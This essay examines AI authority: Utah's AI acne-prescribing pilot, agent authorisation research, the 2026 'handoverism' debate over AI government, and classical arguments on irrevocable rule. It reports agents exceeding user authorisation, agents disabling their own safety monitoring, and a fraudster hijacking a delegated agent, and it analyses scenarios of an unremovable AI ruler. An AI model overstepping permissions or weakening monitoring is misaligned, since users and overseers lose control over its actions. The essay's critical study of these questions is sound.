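Utah has given an AI system more legal power than Albania did, but less prestige. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), the state began a pilot on 5 October 2026 that lets an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The company says this is a first in the United States. Utah already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions.

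The new element in October was permission to prescribe. An AI could have chosen a suitable acne cream well before then, and patients could already ask one for advice. Unlike advice, a prescription changes what a pharmacist may lawfully hand over. The power to prescribe is therefore a small example of a normative power, though not of a right to rule.

The state limited the power in two ways. Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that people apply to the skin, and it gains independence in stages:

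| Patients | What the physician does | The AI's role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves each prescription before it takes effect | It recommends |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews each decision afterwards | It decides, and a person checks every case |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | It decides, and a person checks some cases |

The same model could run throughout. Its output would be a proposal for the hundredth patient and a prescription for the next, even though its ability might not have changed.

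A clean record over these stages would be moderately good evidence. If 3 per cent of the AI's prescriptions were seriously wrong, it would have only about a 5 per cent chance of treating 100 patients without such an error. After 500 clean cases, an error rate above about 0.6 per cent would be unlikely. That may be good enough for acne creams, whose side effects are usually mild, but not for a drug that could kill one patient in 1,000. The record alone therefore cannot determine how much power to grant, because someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. In Utah the state could do so because it already controlled who may prescribe.

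### Agents with more access than permission

AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software, raise the same problem on a smaller scale. An agent with a password to a company's files can open all of them, but the employee who asked it to check one invoice may have wanted it to open only that file. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes the tools an agent can use from what its user has authorised it to do with them. In its terms, a grant passes part of the user's authority to the agent for a task, under stated conditions and within the organisation's rules, and an approval is a person's explicit consent to a sensitive step or a wider grant. Permission at one stage does not carry over to the next, so an agent allowed to read a contract may still have no authority to send it.

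Agents often fail to respect this difference. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) built 286 tasks based on real incidents, each stating what the agent was authorised to do. It tested four models on every task, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three kinds of surrounding software. The agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2 per cent of the 6,864 runs, and more reasoning did not reliably reduce this. Ordinary task pressures led to more overstepping than malicious instructions planted by outsiders. Agents overstepped about as often when no direct harm followed as when it did.

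An unauthorised step matters even if it harms nobody, though some developers would disagree. An assistant who reads his employer's private letters has overstepped even if he keeps their contents to himself, and a test that counted only damage would miss this. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reports two cases, described by OpenAI that month, in which the company's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

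Permission can also grow as it passes along a chain of programs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this "authority drift". A user might ask one agent to book a single flight, and that agent might pass the job to a second one along with a payment card that works for any purchase at any time. A fraudster could then trick the second agent into buying something for him. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because it misuses power it really has on behalf of someone who has none. Robodebt involved a similar drift among human officials, who took a method lawful in a few circumstances and applied it to nearly everyone.

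Engineers can prevent much of this by making access match permission. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes CapScope, a system that uses trusted instructions to work out the most powers a task could require, gives each agent only certain powers within that limit, and checks every use of a tool against them. The paper itself proposes also tying an agent's authority to the evidence that it is safe, so that its permissions could shrink if someone changed the model and the old tests no longer applied. Utah's pilot would need a similar rule if Nolla replaced its model after the five-hundredth patient.

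These methods work best when someone can state in advance what the agent may do. No access list can settle whether an instruction such as "sort out my travel" covers an expensive hotel. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* found that agents could stay within their authorisation more often if they asked the user before finishing. The user would lose some of the time she had hoped to save, but she could decide about the hotel herself.

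## The 2026 proposals to hand government to AI

In late 2026, people in the AI industry argued in public about whether humanity should let AI systems make the decisions that governments now make. The best-known defence of this idea, called "handoverism", is *Against Against Handover*, an essay that the American writer Scott Alexander published in October on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Alexander separates handoverism from successionism because critics often group the two together. Successionists think AI should replace humans in ruling the Earth even if humans suffer for it, a view that almost everyone in AI safety opposes. Handoverists put human interests first, but think AI systems in control might serve those interests best if the systems were aligned, meaning that their goals reliably match what people want. Alexander finds this plausible. A handover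 also differs from a coup or an AI takeover because people would choose it.

### Five kinds of AI government

Parekh lists five versions, starting with the one closest to human government: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Most of the names refer to familiar institutions.

The first proposal, a Kemalist AI, recalls Turkey, where the army saw itself as the guardian of the secular republic that Mustafa Kemal Atatürk founded in 1923. The army overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980 and returned power to civilians each time. A Kemalist AI would presumably leave ordinary government to politicians and step in only if they threatened the constitution. President Claude would put an AI named after Anthropic's model at the head of the executive. In a Parliament of Angels, many AI systems would make the laws together. "Night-watchman state" is an old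 term for a government that protects people from violence, theft and fraud and otherwise leaves them alone.

The God version goes furthest, and Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, thinks Alexander favours it. Alexander writes that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. He suggests the prompt "please arrange the world as you see fit".

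The table takes each name at face value.

| Version | Who would decide | Who would enforce | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | Elected politicians, unless the AI judged that the constitution was in danger | Human officials in normal times, the AI in a crisis | People could amend the constitution, unless the AI saw the amendment as a threat |
| President Claude | The AI, within laws that a legislature passed | Officials and soldiers under the AI's command | Voters or the legislature, if the officials and soldiers sided with them |
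| Parliament of Angels | The AI systems together | A human or automated executive | Voters, if they could replace the systems |
| Night Watchman | The AI on violence, theft and fraud, and people on everything else | The AI | Nobody, unless its designers had left a way |
| God | The AI | The AI | Nobody, unless the AI agreed |

The Night Watchman comes later in the list than the president, even though a president makes far more decisions. That order makes sense if the versions differ mainly in how hard the AI would be to overrule, but by that measure the Kemalist AI may not belong at the weak end. Turkey's officers hanged the prime minister they had overthrown in 1960, and after the 1980 coup they had a new constitution written. A guardian that can overrule the government by force in a crisis, and that decides what counts as a crisis, has final authority in normal times too.

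### What Plan A would transfer

Teslo considers *AI 2040* the most concrete account of a handover. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in July 2026 and describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, named Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They track almost all the world's AI chips, inspect each other's data centres and make AI research public. They also ensure that, if the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the other's computing power before anyone used it to gain a decisive lead. In the mid-2030s they pause AI development once systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems, under heavy guard, to work on alignment.

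Alexander contributed some of the writing but is not a co-author. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), where he speaks only for himself, he writes that once people were very certain that the AI systems were fully aligned, perhaps around 2040, they would hand them the "sovereignty layer" of government and keep the "policy layer". The American president and China's leader would still make day-to-day decisions, but if someone attempted a coup and tried to launch nuclear missiles for no reason, the AI in control of the missiles would refuse.

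Alexander's reason is that by then the remaining dangers would come from people, who might break the treaty, build a dangerous system in secret or start a nuclear war. An aligned AI with the final say could stop them. The transfer could be gradual. *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, an outline of the scenario, says that the scenario's later parts show humans deciding over time when to defer to AI.

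This proposal is close to a Kemalist AI. Humans would apparently keep most of government, and the AI could veto a few catastrophic acts. Such a veto can be quite a modest power. The KGB officers who refused to storm the Russian parliament in 1991 did not become Russia's rulers by refusing, and a missile system that blocked an unlawful launch would do what people hope a decent officer would do.

But an AI that controlled every missile could make threats as well as refuse orders, whereas an officer who refuses an order does not control the other officers. People would therefore be relying on the AI's goals to keep it from going beyond a veto. Astral Codex Ten more or less says this when it explains that the systems would "continue to let humans run the policy layer" because they were fully aligned. A president who governs because an AI lets her has a weaker hold on her office than one who governs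 because the voters chose her and the army obeys the law. The German jurist Carl Schmitt defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, and under Plan A that would be the AI. "Sovereignty layer" is therefore an accurate name, but it describes a much larger transfer of power than a veto over some missile launches.

One argument for Plan A is that the alternative might be a human dictator. The AI Futures Project fears that if the present race continues and the companies manage to align their systems, a tiny group or even one person could control the world's only superintelligences for some months. They would not need anyone else's cooperation to rule. An AI that stopped them would be doing something very valuable, whether or not it had the right to keep the weapons afterwards.

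### Services and rulers

A defender of any of the five versions could treat the state as a provider of services, such as guarding borders, settling disputes and repairing roads. People already let machines perform many services, such as operating lifts, and few mind as long as the machine does the job well. If an AI could do everything a government does, and do it better, insisting on human government might seem sentimental.

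According to *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026), some people inside Anthropic reason similarly. They expect AI to become demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases and preventing disasters, and they think refusing to hand over control would then be irrational or even unethical. Proponents compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that once the cars are statistically safer than human drivers, it is logical for people to drive much less.

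The comparison is a good one, but it does not justify a full handover of government. A passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go, can get out, and does not have to pay for a journey she did not want. Even a perfect safety record would not make it acceptable for the car to take her somewhere she had not chosen. A government decides which services to provide, who pays for them and whom to force, and people disagree about all of these. The argument from services is strong for delivering the post or timing traffic lights, where people mostly agree on the aim. It is much weaker for deciding how long a burglar should spend in prison.

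A person who hires a better accountant can still dismiss him. Good service gives people a reason to employ an AI, but under the God version the AI would no longer be an employee they could dismiss. Defenders of that version would have to answer Estlund's question about what makes an expert anyone's boss.

### What right each version could have

An AI might govern well in any of the five roles, but some of the roles would be much easier to justify than others.

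A Kemalist AI would need very little authority to refuse a mad launch. Simmons thinks even a state with no right to rule may punish a rapist, because anyone may, and by the same reasoning anyone may stop a mass murder. A standing power to decide when an elected government has gone too far needs a better justification. A functionalist like Buchanan could accept it if nothing less would protect people's basic rights. A democrat might compare this power to a constitutional court's, since such a court can also overrule the majority, but the AI would need similar ties to the voters to have any democratic authority. In many countries elected politicians choose the judges, and a large enough majority can amend the constitution the judges apply.

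President Claude has the best prospects on the democratic account, because citizens could elect Claude for a fixed term and remain the source of its powers. Many countries would first have to change their constitutions. The United States, for example, requires a president to be a natural-born citizen who is at least 35. Voters would also need to know what they were electing. If Anthropic retrained Claude during its term, an unelected company would have changed how the president behaves, so public control of the updates would matter at least as much as the election.

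The case for a Parliament of Angels depends on whom the angels work for. If each citizen could instruct and replace one angel, and all the angels had equal weight, citizens might have a more equal say than present parliaments give them. If the angels instead worked out what was best for everybody, they would resemble Slater's Landru, and citizens could make the same complaint as Landru's, that they had too little part in the decision.

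Astral Codex Ten imagines something between the two, in which countries, companies or individuals give AI systems their own values and the systems settle conflicts through "incomprehensible economic bargaining". Christiano thinks people must be able to see that the state treats them as equals, and they cannot see this in a bargain they don't understand, even if it is fair. Stilz would ask whether people could affirm such a procedure. Perhaps they could, since most people accept courts whose judgments they never read, but they also know that lawyers and journalists can read those judgments.

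A Night Watchman would stay closest to what anyone is entitled to do. Murder is wrong even without a law against it, so an AI that stops a murderer needs no authority over him, and even Simmons might not object. Theft is harder, because someone has to settle the boundary between the neighbours in Bergen before either can steal the other's land. The watchman's role could stay small if it applied property laws that Norwegians had made, but if it wrote its own, it would decide who owned what, which is a large part of governing. Either way, it would have at most a liberty to rule, because people would not owe the watchman their duty not to murder.

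The God version fits none of these accounts well. Consent theorists would want every person's agreement. Buchanan might be impressed by how thoroughly the AI protected human rights, but he holds that where democratic institutions exist, a government needs democratic authorisation to be legitimate. Christiano would leave the right to rule with the citizens. A godlike AI could easily give each subject a justification, as Williams requires, but if it also shaped what people read and learned, their acceptance of that justification would be little evidence of its legitimacy.

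Raz's service conception offers the best argument for giving such an AI authority, since the AI might help people act on their own reasons far better than they could alone. But Raz's independence condition excludes from authority matters that people should decide for themselves, and the direction of humanity seems to be one of them.

Another question is who would type the prompt. Alexander writes of people determining "to our own satisfaction" that the AI is aligned, and most of the difficulty is in deciding whom "our" includes. An engineer who typed "please arrange the world as you see fit" could give the AI enormous power but not a right to govern Brazil, because she has no such right herself. A worldwide vote would be a better start, though it is unclear whether even a unanimous vote could authorise a ruler whom nobody could later remove.

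### Consent and self-determination

Teslo, a scientist and writer, makes consent one of her main objections. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover, or when most of humanity would consent to one. Someone at a large AI company told her that rule by an AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other option once superintelligence existed, and that it would still be much better than everyone dying.

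Her other objection would still apply if voters approved the handover in a referendum. She argues that even under a kind AI, people would become "comfortably maintained inhabitants of a civilisation whose direction is no longer ours to decide". She also worries that they might no longer be useful to one another. Because this objection concerns how people would live, a handoverist could fairly reply that a well-aligned AI would notice if they were miserable and change its policies. But if the AI gave people back self-determination because it had decided this was good for them, they would still have it only with the AI's permission.

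In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Jack Despain Zhou (2026) declares that he does not consent. He argues that full alignment is impossible because each person and each group is a coalition of wills struggling for control, with no single will for an AI to align with. In his view, any permanent settlement would create permanent losers, who would be right to reject it, and so "nobody owes allegiance" to a force that claims authority over everyone.

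The argument about losers is stronger than the one about alignment. An AI can treat people decently even if they don't share one will, just as a good judge can be fair to two litigants who both want to win. But losers in a democracy can accept defeat partly because they may win next time. If a handover in 2040 settled how much people may change themselves, or who gets which part of space, those who lost might never have another chance.

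The effect of Zhou's refusal would depend on what the right to rule rests on. If it requires each person's consent, an AI would have no right to rule him, however many others agreed. If it rests on urgent public ends, he could not veto AI rule by himself, just as one Norwegian cannot veto the police. He would still have a complaint that does not apply to the Norwegian police, because Norwegians can vote to change how the police work.

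It is unclear how many people agree with him. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, calls handover "extremely unpopular" with the general public. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports a Reuters/Ipsos survey from earlier in the year in which 57 per cent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community, 14 per cent were comfortable with one nearby, and 77 per cent worried that data centres would raise electricity costs. The survey shows hostility to the industry, but people can oppose data centres because of noise or electricity bills without having any view about government by AI.

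A 2021 survey did ask about government. IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about cutting the number of seats held by members of their national parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Fifty-one per cent of Europeans and 75 per cent of Chinese respondents were in favour, while 60 per cent of Americans were against. Most of these people had never used a capable chatbot, and some may only have wanted fewer politicians. The proposal was also far milder than the God version, since humans would have kept the other seats.

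Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the large companies holds some version of handoverism, and Parekh reports that she puts the share higher among people in core roles at those companies. This is her impression from conversations, not a poll. If she is roughly right, the people closest to the technology differ sharply from the public that Williams describes. Both groups' opinions matter to whether an AI government would have descriptive legitimacy, and it would start with very little if most of its subjects had never wanted it. Neither group's opinion would settle whether it had the right to rule.

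### Amodei's line between governing and doing tasks

On 25 November 2026 Axios published Mills's report that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI, and that rival executives were objecting. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" that month, according to Castro. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, answered the report the same day, calling it absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that AI should be subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security.

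Amodei compared the question to old arguments for autocracy. He argued that even if a central authority could decide things more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. This is very nearly the distinction between governing well and having the right to govern. His claim may be too strong as a universal rule, since people give up some self-government in emergencies. Britain, for example, held no general election between 1935 and 1945. But Parliament voted to postpone the election, so Britons could say that their government was still legitimate even though they had given up some self-determination.

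Amodei opposes handing governance to AI but has mixed views about automating particular tasks. His examples in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) are driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. He thinks giving AI more freedom in such tasks is clearly desirable in many cases and will save many lives. He also thinks it may make sense to slow or stop some uses, to limit job disruption or to keep AI from developing more powerful AI on its own.

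The distinction is sound, and it matches the difference between a passenger who chooses the destination and one who does not. It is harder to apply to cases in between. Mills reports that Amodei said in February that society would really want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. That could mean landing a plane in fog, which is a task, or deciding which of two patients gets the only liver, which somebody has to decide on behalf of the public. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* mentions, as one possibility, a future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps by standards derived from human values. Governments do something similar when they set taxes and benefits, so this belongs on the governing side of his line.

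Government could also pass to AI one small task at a time. If software drafted the budget, assessed benefit claims and chose which tax returns to audit, ministers might go on signing everything without really deciding anything. Government would then have been handed over without anyone choosing to do so or having a chance to refuse. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears something like this, and Castro quotes his worry that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science.

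Williams does not believe Amodei's denial. He thinks one can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's own writing, and he points to much more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. He adds that handoverism is mainstream in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good, and that the movement strongly influences the company. Parekh mentions one such leader, the co-founder Tom Brown, who spoke of an expected "handoff" in a 2025 interview.

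Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that Amodei's statement matches everything else he knows Amodei to have said in public. The closest thing to a contradiction he found was a 2023 slide that described Anthropic's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and he doubts that the slide went through full corporate approval. He notes that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who joined Anthropic in 2024, has also disavowed handoverism.

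On this evidence, Mowshowitz has the better case about Amodei personally. Colleagues' opinions are weak evidence of what a chief executive thinks, and a person can expect a handover without wanting one. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who calls the belief in a coming handover a "silent consensus", says some who hold it do not think a handover would be good. Williams's suspicion is more reasonable when applied to Anthropic as a company, because many people there will influence what its systems do, and Amodei's views do not bind them.

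Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, accepts that Amodei means what he says, but objects that nobody voted for the technology and that a democratic process would have begun by asking whether to build it at all. Lovely is sure that no public would have agreed, which is a guess. The objection is stronger for AI than for the printing press or the car, which nobody voted for either. The inventors of the car did not think it might be able to govern them, while Amodei has long thought that AI could be dangerous enough to threaten human survival.

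Lovely also quotes a February podcast in which Amodei said that representative governments might one day have input into Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. He would not do it yet "because the legislative process is so slow". This is an argument from efficiency, and he later said that society should never sacrifice legitimacy for efficiency. A private company may reasonably write the instructions for its own product without asking a legislature, but this becomes harder to justify as the product makes more public decisions. Amodei seemed to recognise this in September, when he told CBS that some joint oversight by democratically elected governments might be the right direction, though it would take years.

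### If nobody has a better plan

Mowshowitz dislikes handover, but he thinks most of its opponents are avoiding the problem. The only alternative he knows of that is less likely to end badly is not building superintelligence, though he would welcome a better plan. He thinks the leaders of AI companies have nothing better to offer, know that people do not want a handover, and talk vaguely about democracy in the hope that someone will work it out later.

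His example is a proposal from Boaz Barak, who wants humans to keep control by using AI to monitor AI. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz calls the post excellent of its kind, but says the plan would work only if somebody capped the speed of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to do that. Parekh prefers a world in which billions of AI systems work for eight billion people. That would avoid a single ruler, but Parekh would need to explain what happens when some systems become much stronger than the rest.

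If Mowshowitz is right about all the alternatives, a functionalist could say that once superintelligence existed, only an AI government could keep people safe, and that it would therefore be justified in ruling. If that argument is right, the AI government would have a liberty to rule, and perhaps a power to impose duties where people had to coordinate. Its justification would be much like that of a stranger who takes the wheel when the driver has fainted. Nobody would owe the stranger obedience for the rest of the journey, and he ought to give back the wheel when the driver wakes up.

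The argument also works only after someone has built superintelligence. Until then, by Mowshowitz's own account, there is another option, so companies cannot yet claim necessity. A man who sets fire to a theatre may be the only person who knows the way out, and the audience would be wise to follow him, but the fire would not justify his having taken charge of the building. If a company built a superintelligence that only another AI could restrain, everyone else might have to accept the second AI's rule, but they would have a serious complaint against the company for leaving them no choice.

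Banning superintelligence would also require a ruler of a kind, because someone would have to stop everyone who tried to build it. Plan A includes chip tracking, inspections and treaties even though it only delays superintelligence, and a permanent ban would need them for longer. Many countries would have to accept intrusive rules, and some of their citizens would object that they had never agreed to them. But human governments could make and enforce those rules, voters in democracies could change their minds, and a later generation could repeal the ban if it found a safe way to build superintelligence.

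## Whether people can authorise a ruler they could not remove

Voters who chose the God version of AI government could not take back their choice, unlike voters who banned superintelligence. Suppose that Slater's citizens, who had voted to let Landru make every decision, held a second referendum and voted to destroy its off switch. The vote was fair, Landru had described its plans honestly, and 90 per cent of voters said yes. Most voters would then have given the real, informed agreement that consent theorists ask for and governments hardly ever get. The remaining question is whether anyone can agree to such a thing.

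### The case for a binding vote

Hobbes thought that people can authorise a ruler they could not remove. In *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, he describes a crowd that sets up a ruler by majority vote. Its members agree with one another to treat the ruler's actions as their own. The ruler promises nothing, so he cannot break the agreement, and his subjects may not depose him or change the form of government without his permission. A man he punishes for trying has authorised his own punishment. This arrangement would suit an AI ruler surprisingly well, since people could set one up without settling whether software can make a promise.

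Hobbes's main reason is that if the ruler held power on conditions, some subjects would say he had broken them, others would deny it, and no judge could decide between them, so they would go back to fighting. Written limits would not help, because covenants are "but words and breath" without a sword to enforce them, and the ruler holds the sword.

Even Hobbes limits what subjects owe their ruler. In chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, he says that they owe obedience only while the ruler has the power to protect them. He also thinks that a promise not to defend one's own body is void, so a justly condemned man may still resist his executioners. The first limit would hardly ever apply to Landru, which would always have the power to protect people. On a literal reading of Hobbes, it could neglect them and keep its right to rule.

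Hobbes was writing at the time of the English civil wars, and his argument is weaker where people have a peaceful way to settle such disputes. When millions of people disagree about whether the government has failed, they can hold an election, and the loser leaves once officials have counted the votes. Hobbes also held that whatever a ruler does counts as the subjects' own act, which is hard to believe if they can never remove the ruler. A woman who gives her brother power of attorney answers for what he signs, partly because she can cancel the power if he signs something foolish. If she could never cancel it, it would be odd to keep calling his signatures hers.

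Voters have a better argument, which is that they are binding themselves in advance. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and tells them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. When he begs, they tighten the ropes. They seem to have done right, because he gave the order with a clear head and begged under the influence of the song. Landru's voters might likewise fear that a future majority would panic, or follow a demagogue, and switch Landru off when they needed it most. They might also fear that a general could capture the off switch and make himself dictator by threatening to use it.

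The worry about the general is serious, but Ulysses gave up much less than the voters would. The ropes held him for a short stretch of sea, against a danger he knew about beforehand, and his crew untied him afterwards. He also bound only himself. The song had clouded his judgement when he begged for release, whereas voters who turned against Landru after thirty years might have learned something about it.

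### Freedom to give up freedom

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), defended laws that prevent people from selling themselves into slavery. Mill usually opposed protecting adults from their own choices, because a person's free choice of something is evidence that it is good for him, or at least bearable. But someone who sells himself gives up his freedom. Afterwards he stays because he has to, so his staying is no longer evidence that the arrangement suits him. Landru's subjects would be in the same position. Voters who re-elect a government give some rough evidence that they can put up with it, but after the second referendum Landru's subjects could no longer give any.

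Robert Nozick, by contrast, thought that a free society would let people sell themselves into slavery. Slavery is also an imperfect comparison, because Landru's subjects might choose their own work, homes and friends, and have more freedom in daily life than most people have now. Mill distinguished giving up freedom from accepting particular limits on it, which he thought life constantly requires. But Landru could change the limits at any time, so the voters would be giving up control over all of them.

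Mill doubted whether people should ever be unable to withdraw from an agreement, except perhaps one about money. He cited the Prussian writer Wilhelm von Humboldt, who thought that no promise of personal service should be legally binding beyond a limited time. Mill added that someone who withdraws must consider the people who have relied on her. A country that dismissed Landru would therefore have to consider, for example, the patients whose treatment Landru was managing, but it would not have to keep Landru for ever for their sake.

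None of this explains what the majority could do to the 10 per cent who voted no. Hobbes told dissenters to accept the majority's choice or return to a state of war, in which anyone could kill them without injustice. Rousseau asked how a hundred men who want a master can have the right to vote on behalf of ten who do not. He argued that majority rule itself depends on an earlier unanimous agreement. People might well have agreed to let majorities choose their laws without agreeing to let one majority end all later votes.

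Rousseau's own social contract requires each person to surrender all his rights to the whole community, but he remains a member of it and gains the same rights over the others as they gain over him. A people that gives itself to a master gains no such rights. In *That Sovereignty Is Inalienable*, a chapter in book II of *The Social Contract*, Rousseau argues that a people can transmit its power but not its will. It can say that it now wants what a certain man wants, but not that it will want whatever he wants tomorrow. He concludes that a people that promises simply to obey stops being a people.

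This rules out too much as a general claim about the will, since anyone who borrows money commits herself to repaying it later. But a borrower knows what she will have to repay, whereas Landru's voters would be promising to accept laws on subjects nobody had thought of yet.

Rousseau also allowed a ruler's commands to count as the people's will when the people are free to oppose them but stay silent. So if the voters had kept the switch, Landru's laws might have had the people's authority for as long as they chose to leave Landru running. Without the switch, their silence would no longer count as agreement, even if Landru made the same laws.

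### A trust that lapses

Locke, in the *Second Treatise*, described government as a trust. The people give their rulers power for certain purposes, and rulers who betray those purposes forfeit it to the people. Nobody has the right to put his own life under another's absolute and arbitrary will, so nobody can give a government that kind of power over him. People also keep the right to judge whether their rulers have broken the trust. Hobbes had warned that letting subjects judge their rulers would bring back civil war. Locke answered that people bear great mistakes and many bad laws without mutiny, and rise only after "a long train of Abuses". He added that rulers who know the people may rise are less likely to provoke them.

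If no court can decide between ruler and people, Locke lets the people "appeal to Heaven", meaning that they may take up arms. Taking up arms against Landru would be useless. Locke thought that telling people of their right to resist only after a tyrant has enslaved them was "rather Mockery than Relief", and he concluded that they have a right to prevent tyranny as well as to escape it. On this view, citizens who tried to save the off switch would not have to show that Landru had done anything wrong.

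Locke's example of two thieves helps explain why a mistake that nobody can correct deserves special treatment. A traveller may kill a robber who demands his purse at sword point, even if the purse is almost empty, because nothing could restore the traveller's life if he lost it. He may not kill a man who refuses to return £100 that the traveller left with him, because a court can restore the money. A bad tax law is like the £100, however large the tax, as long as voters can repeal it and compensate the people who paid.

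Even a promise that bound every voter might not bind their grandchildren. In 1790 the politician Edmund Burke relied on a declaration of 1689 in which the English Parliament had submitted the people, "their heirs and posterities for ever", to William and Mary. Thomas Paine replied in *Rights of Man* (1791) that any law which tries to control posterity for ever is void, because "man has no property in man" and no generation owns the ones that follow.

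Landru's country would face this objection within a few decades. If people vote from the age of 18, everyone lives to 80 and the population stays steady, then after 31 years half the electorate would have had no vote in the referendum, and after 62 years none of the original voters would be left. Thomas Jefferson made a similar calculation in 1789, when people died younger, and proposed that every law should expire after 19 years. James Madison replied that this would leave people unsure of their property rights, and that later generations also benefit from what earlier ones borrow and build.

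Madison argues convincingly against giving laws expiry dates, but Paine's position does not depend on them. Paine thought that old laws stay in force because the living could repeal them and do not. Every generation inherits debts, borders and laws it never chose, but Landru would be the first such inheritance that no generation could change.

### Constitutions and central banks

Democracies put some decisions out of voters' reach. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. Many countries leave interest rates to independent central banks because, as Rost explains, elected politicians are always tempted to stimulate the economy for a short-term gain and let inflation rise. A defender of the second referendum could call Landru a larger example of the same practice.

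But Germans could still undo their constitution. Under its own terms, it ends if the German people freely adopt a new one, though lawyers dispute whether a new one could drop the protected principles. More importantly, the ban on amendments depends on judges, officials and soldiers to enforce it, and they are mostly German citizens. If nearly all of them stopped believing in it, nobody would enforce it. The ban also protects voters' ability to dismiss a government, which Landru's voters would be giving up.

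A central bank is easier to correct. It publishes its minutes, and its officials testify to legislators, who can see whether inflation is near the target, appoint new leaders and change the bank's mandate. New Zealand's parliament, for example, added employment to its central bank's goals in 2018 and removed it in 2023. Rost cites Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, who thinks such delegation is legitimate only if the mandate is clear and limited.

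The Romans gave a dictator much wider powers than any central banker has, but for six months at most. Cincinnatus, Rost's example, became dictator in 458 BC, ended a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. In 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. His opponents could no longer wait for his term to end, and within weeks a group of senators stabbed him to death.

| Arrangement | What it puts out of reach | How people can undo it |
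|---|---|---|
| Ulysses at the mast | Steering towards the Sirens | The crew unties him when the ship has passed |
| Germany's ban on certain amendments | Abolishing democracy or human dignity by amendment | Perhaps a new constitution, and in practice officials who stop enforcing the ban |
| Independent central bank | Day-to-day control of interest rates | New appointments, a new law or, for the euro, a new treaty |
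| Roman dictator | Most checks on one man | They wait six months |
| Landru without a switch | Every decision of government | They cannot |

### What subjects must be able to tell

If the voters had kept the switch, they would still have needed to know when to use it. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that rulers have authority only if the people who authorised them can tell whether they are exercising power rightfully. He calls this the publicity requirement and supports it by comparing authorisation with consent. A person cannot properly consent to something she knows nothing about. Third parties may also need to know that she has consented. If she goes abroad and lets a friend use her car, her neighbour has reason to stop him from driving it unless he can show that she agreed, perhaps by producing her keys. And since people can withdraw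 their consent, they need to be able to check that it still stands.

Lazar imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record of their names. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up litter he did not drop. She cannot show that anyone appointed her, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her authority. That goes a little too far, because one could also say that she has the authority and he has a perfect excuse for ignoring it. Lazar's point about withdrawal is stronger, since the town cannot dismiss constables it cannot identify.

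The powerful meet this requirement if a reasonably competent citizen could find out what rules a system applies, what evidence it uses and who is responsible for it. They need not explain every decision to every citizen, and elected representatives could examine military secrets on everyone's behalf. Lazar considers the objection that patients rightly prefer a treatment that works to one that doctors can explain. He answers that trials can measure whether a treatment works, and that patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors, while people often have neither assurance about those who govern them. He allows that an overwhelmingly important task can sometimes justify power that fails these tests, but he thinks people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator.

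Other philosophers, including Danaher in *The Threat of Algocracy*, have made hidden reasoning the main objection to "algocracy", or rule by algorithms. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity makes rule illegitimate only because opaque government violates the public's rights and the obligations that rulers owe to the public. Algorithms, he argues, do not seem to be subject to such obligations in the relevant way. An opaque program may therefore owe nobody an explanation, unlike a minister, who wrongs the voters she answers to when she hides her reasons. Volkov concludes that the standards philosophers developed for human rulers apply with less force to algorithms. Critics of algocracy therefore need new grounds for calling it illegitimate, though he does not conclude that it is legitimate.

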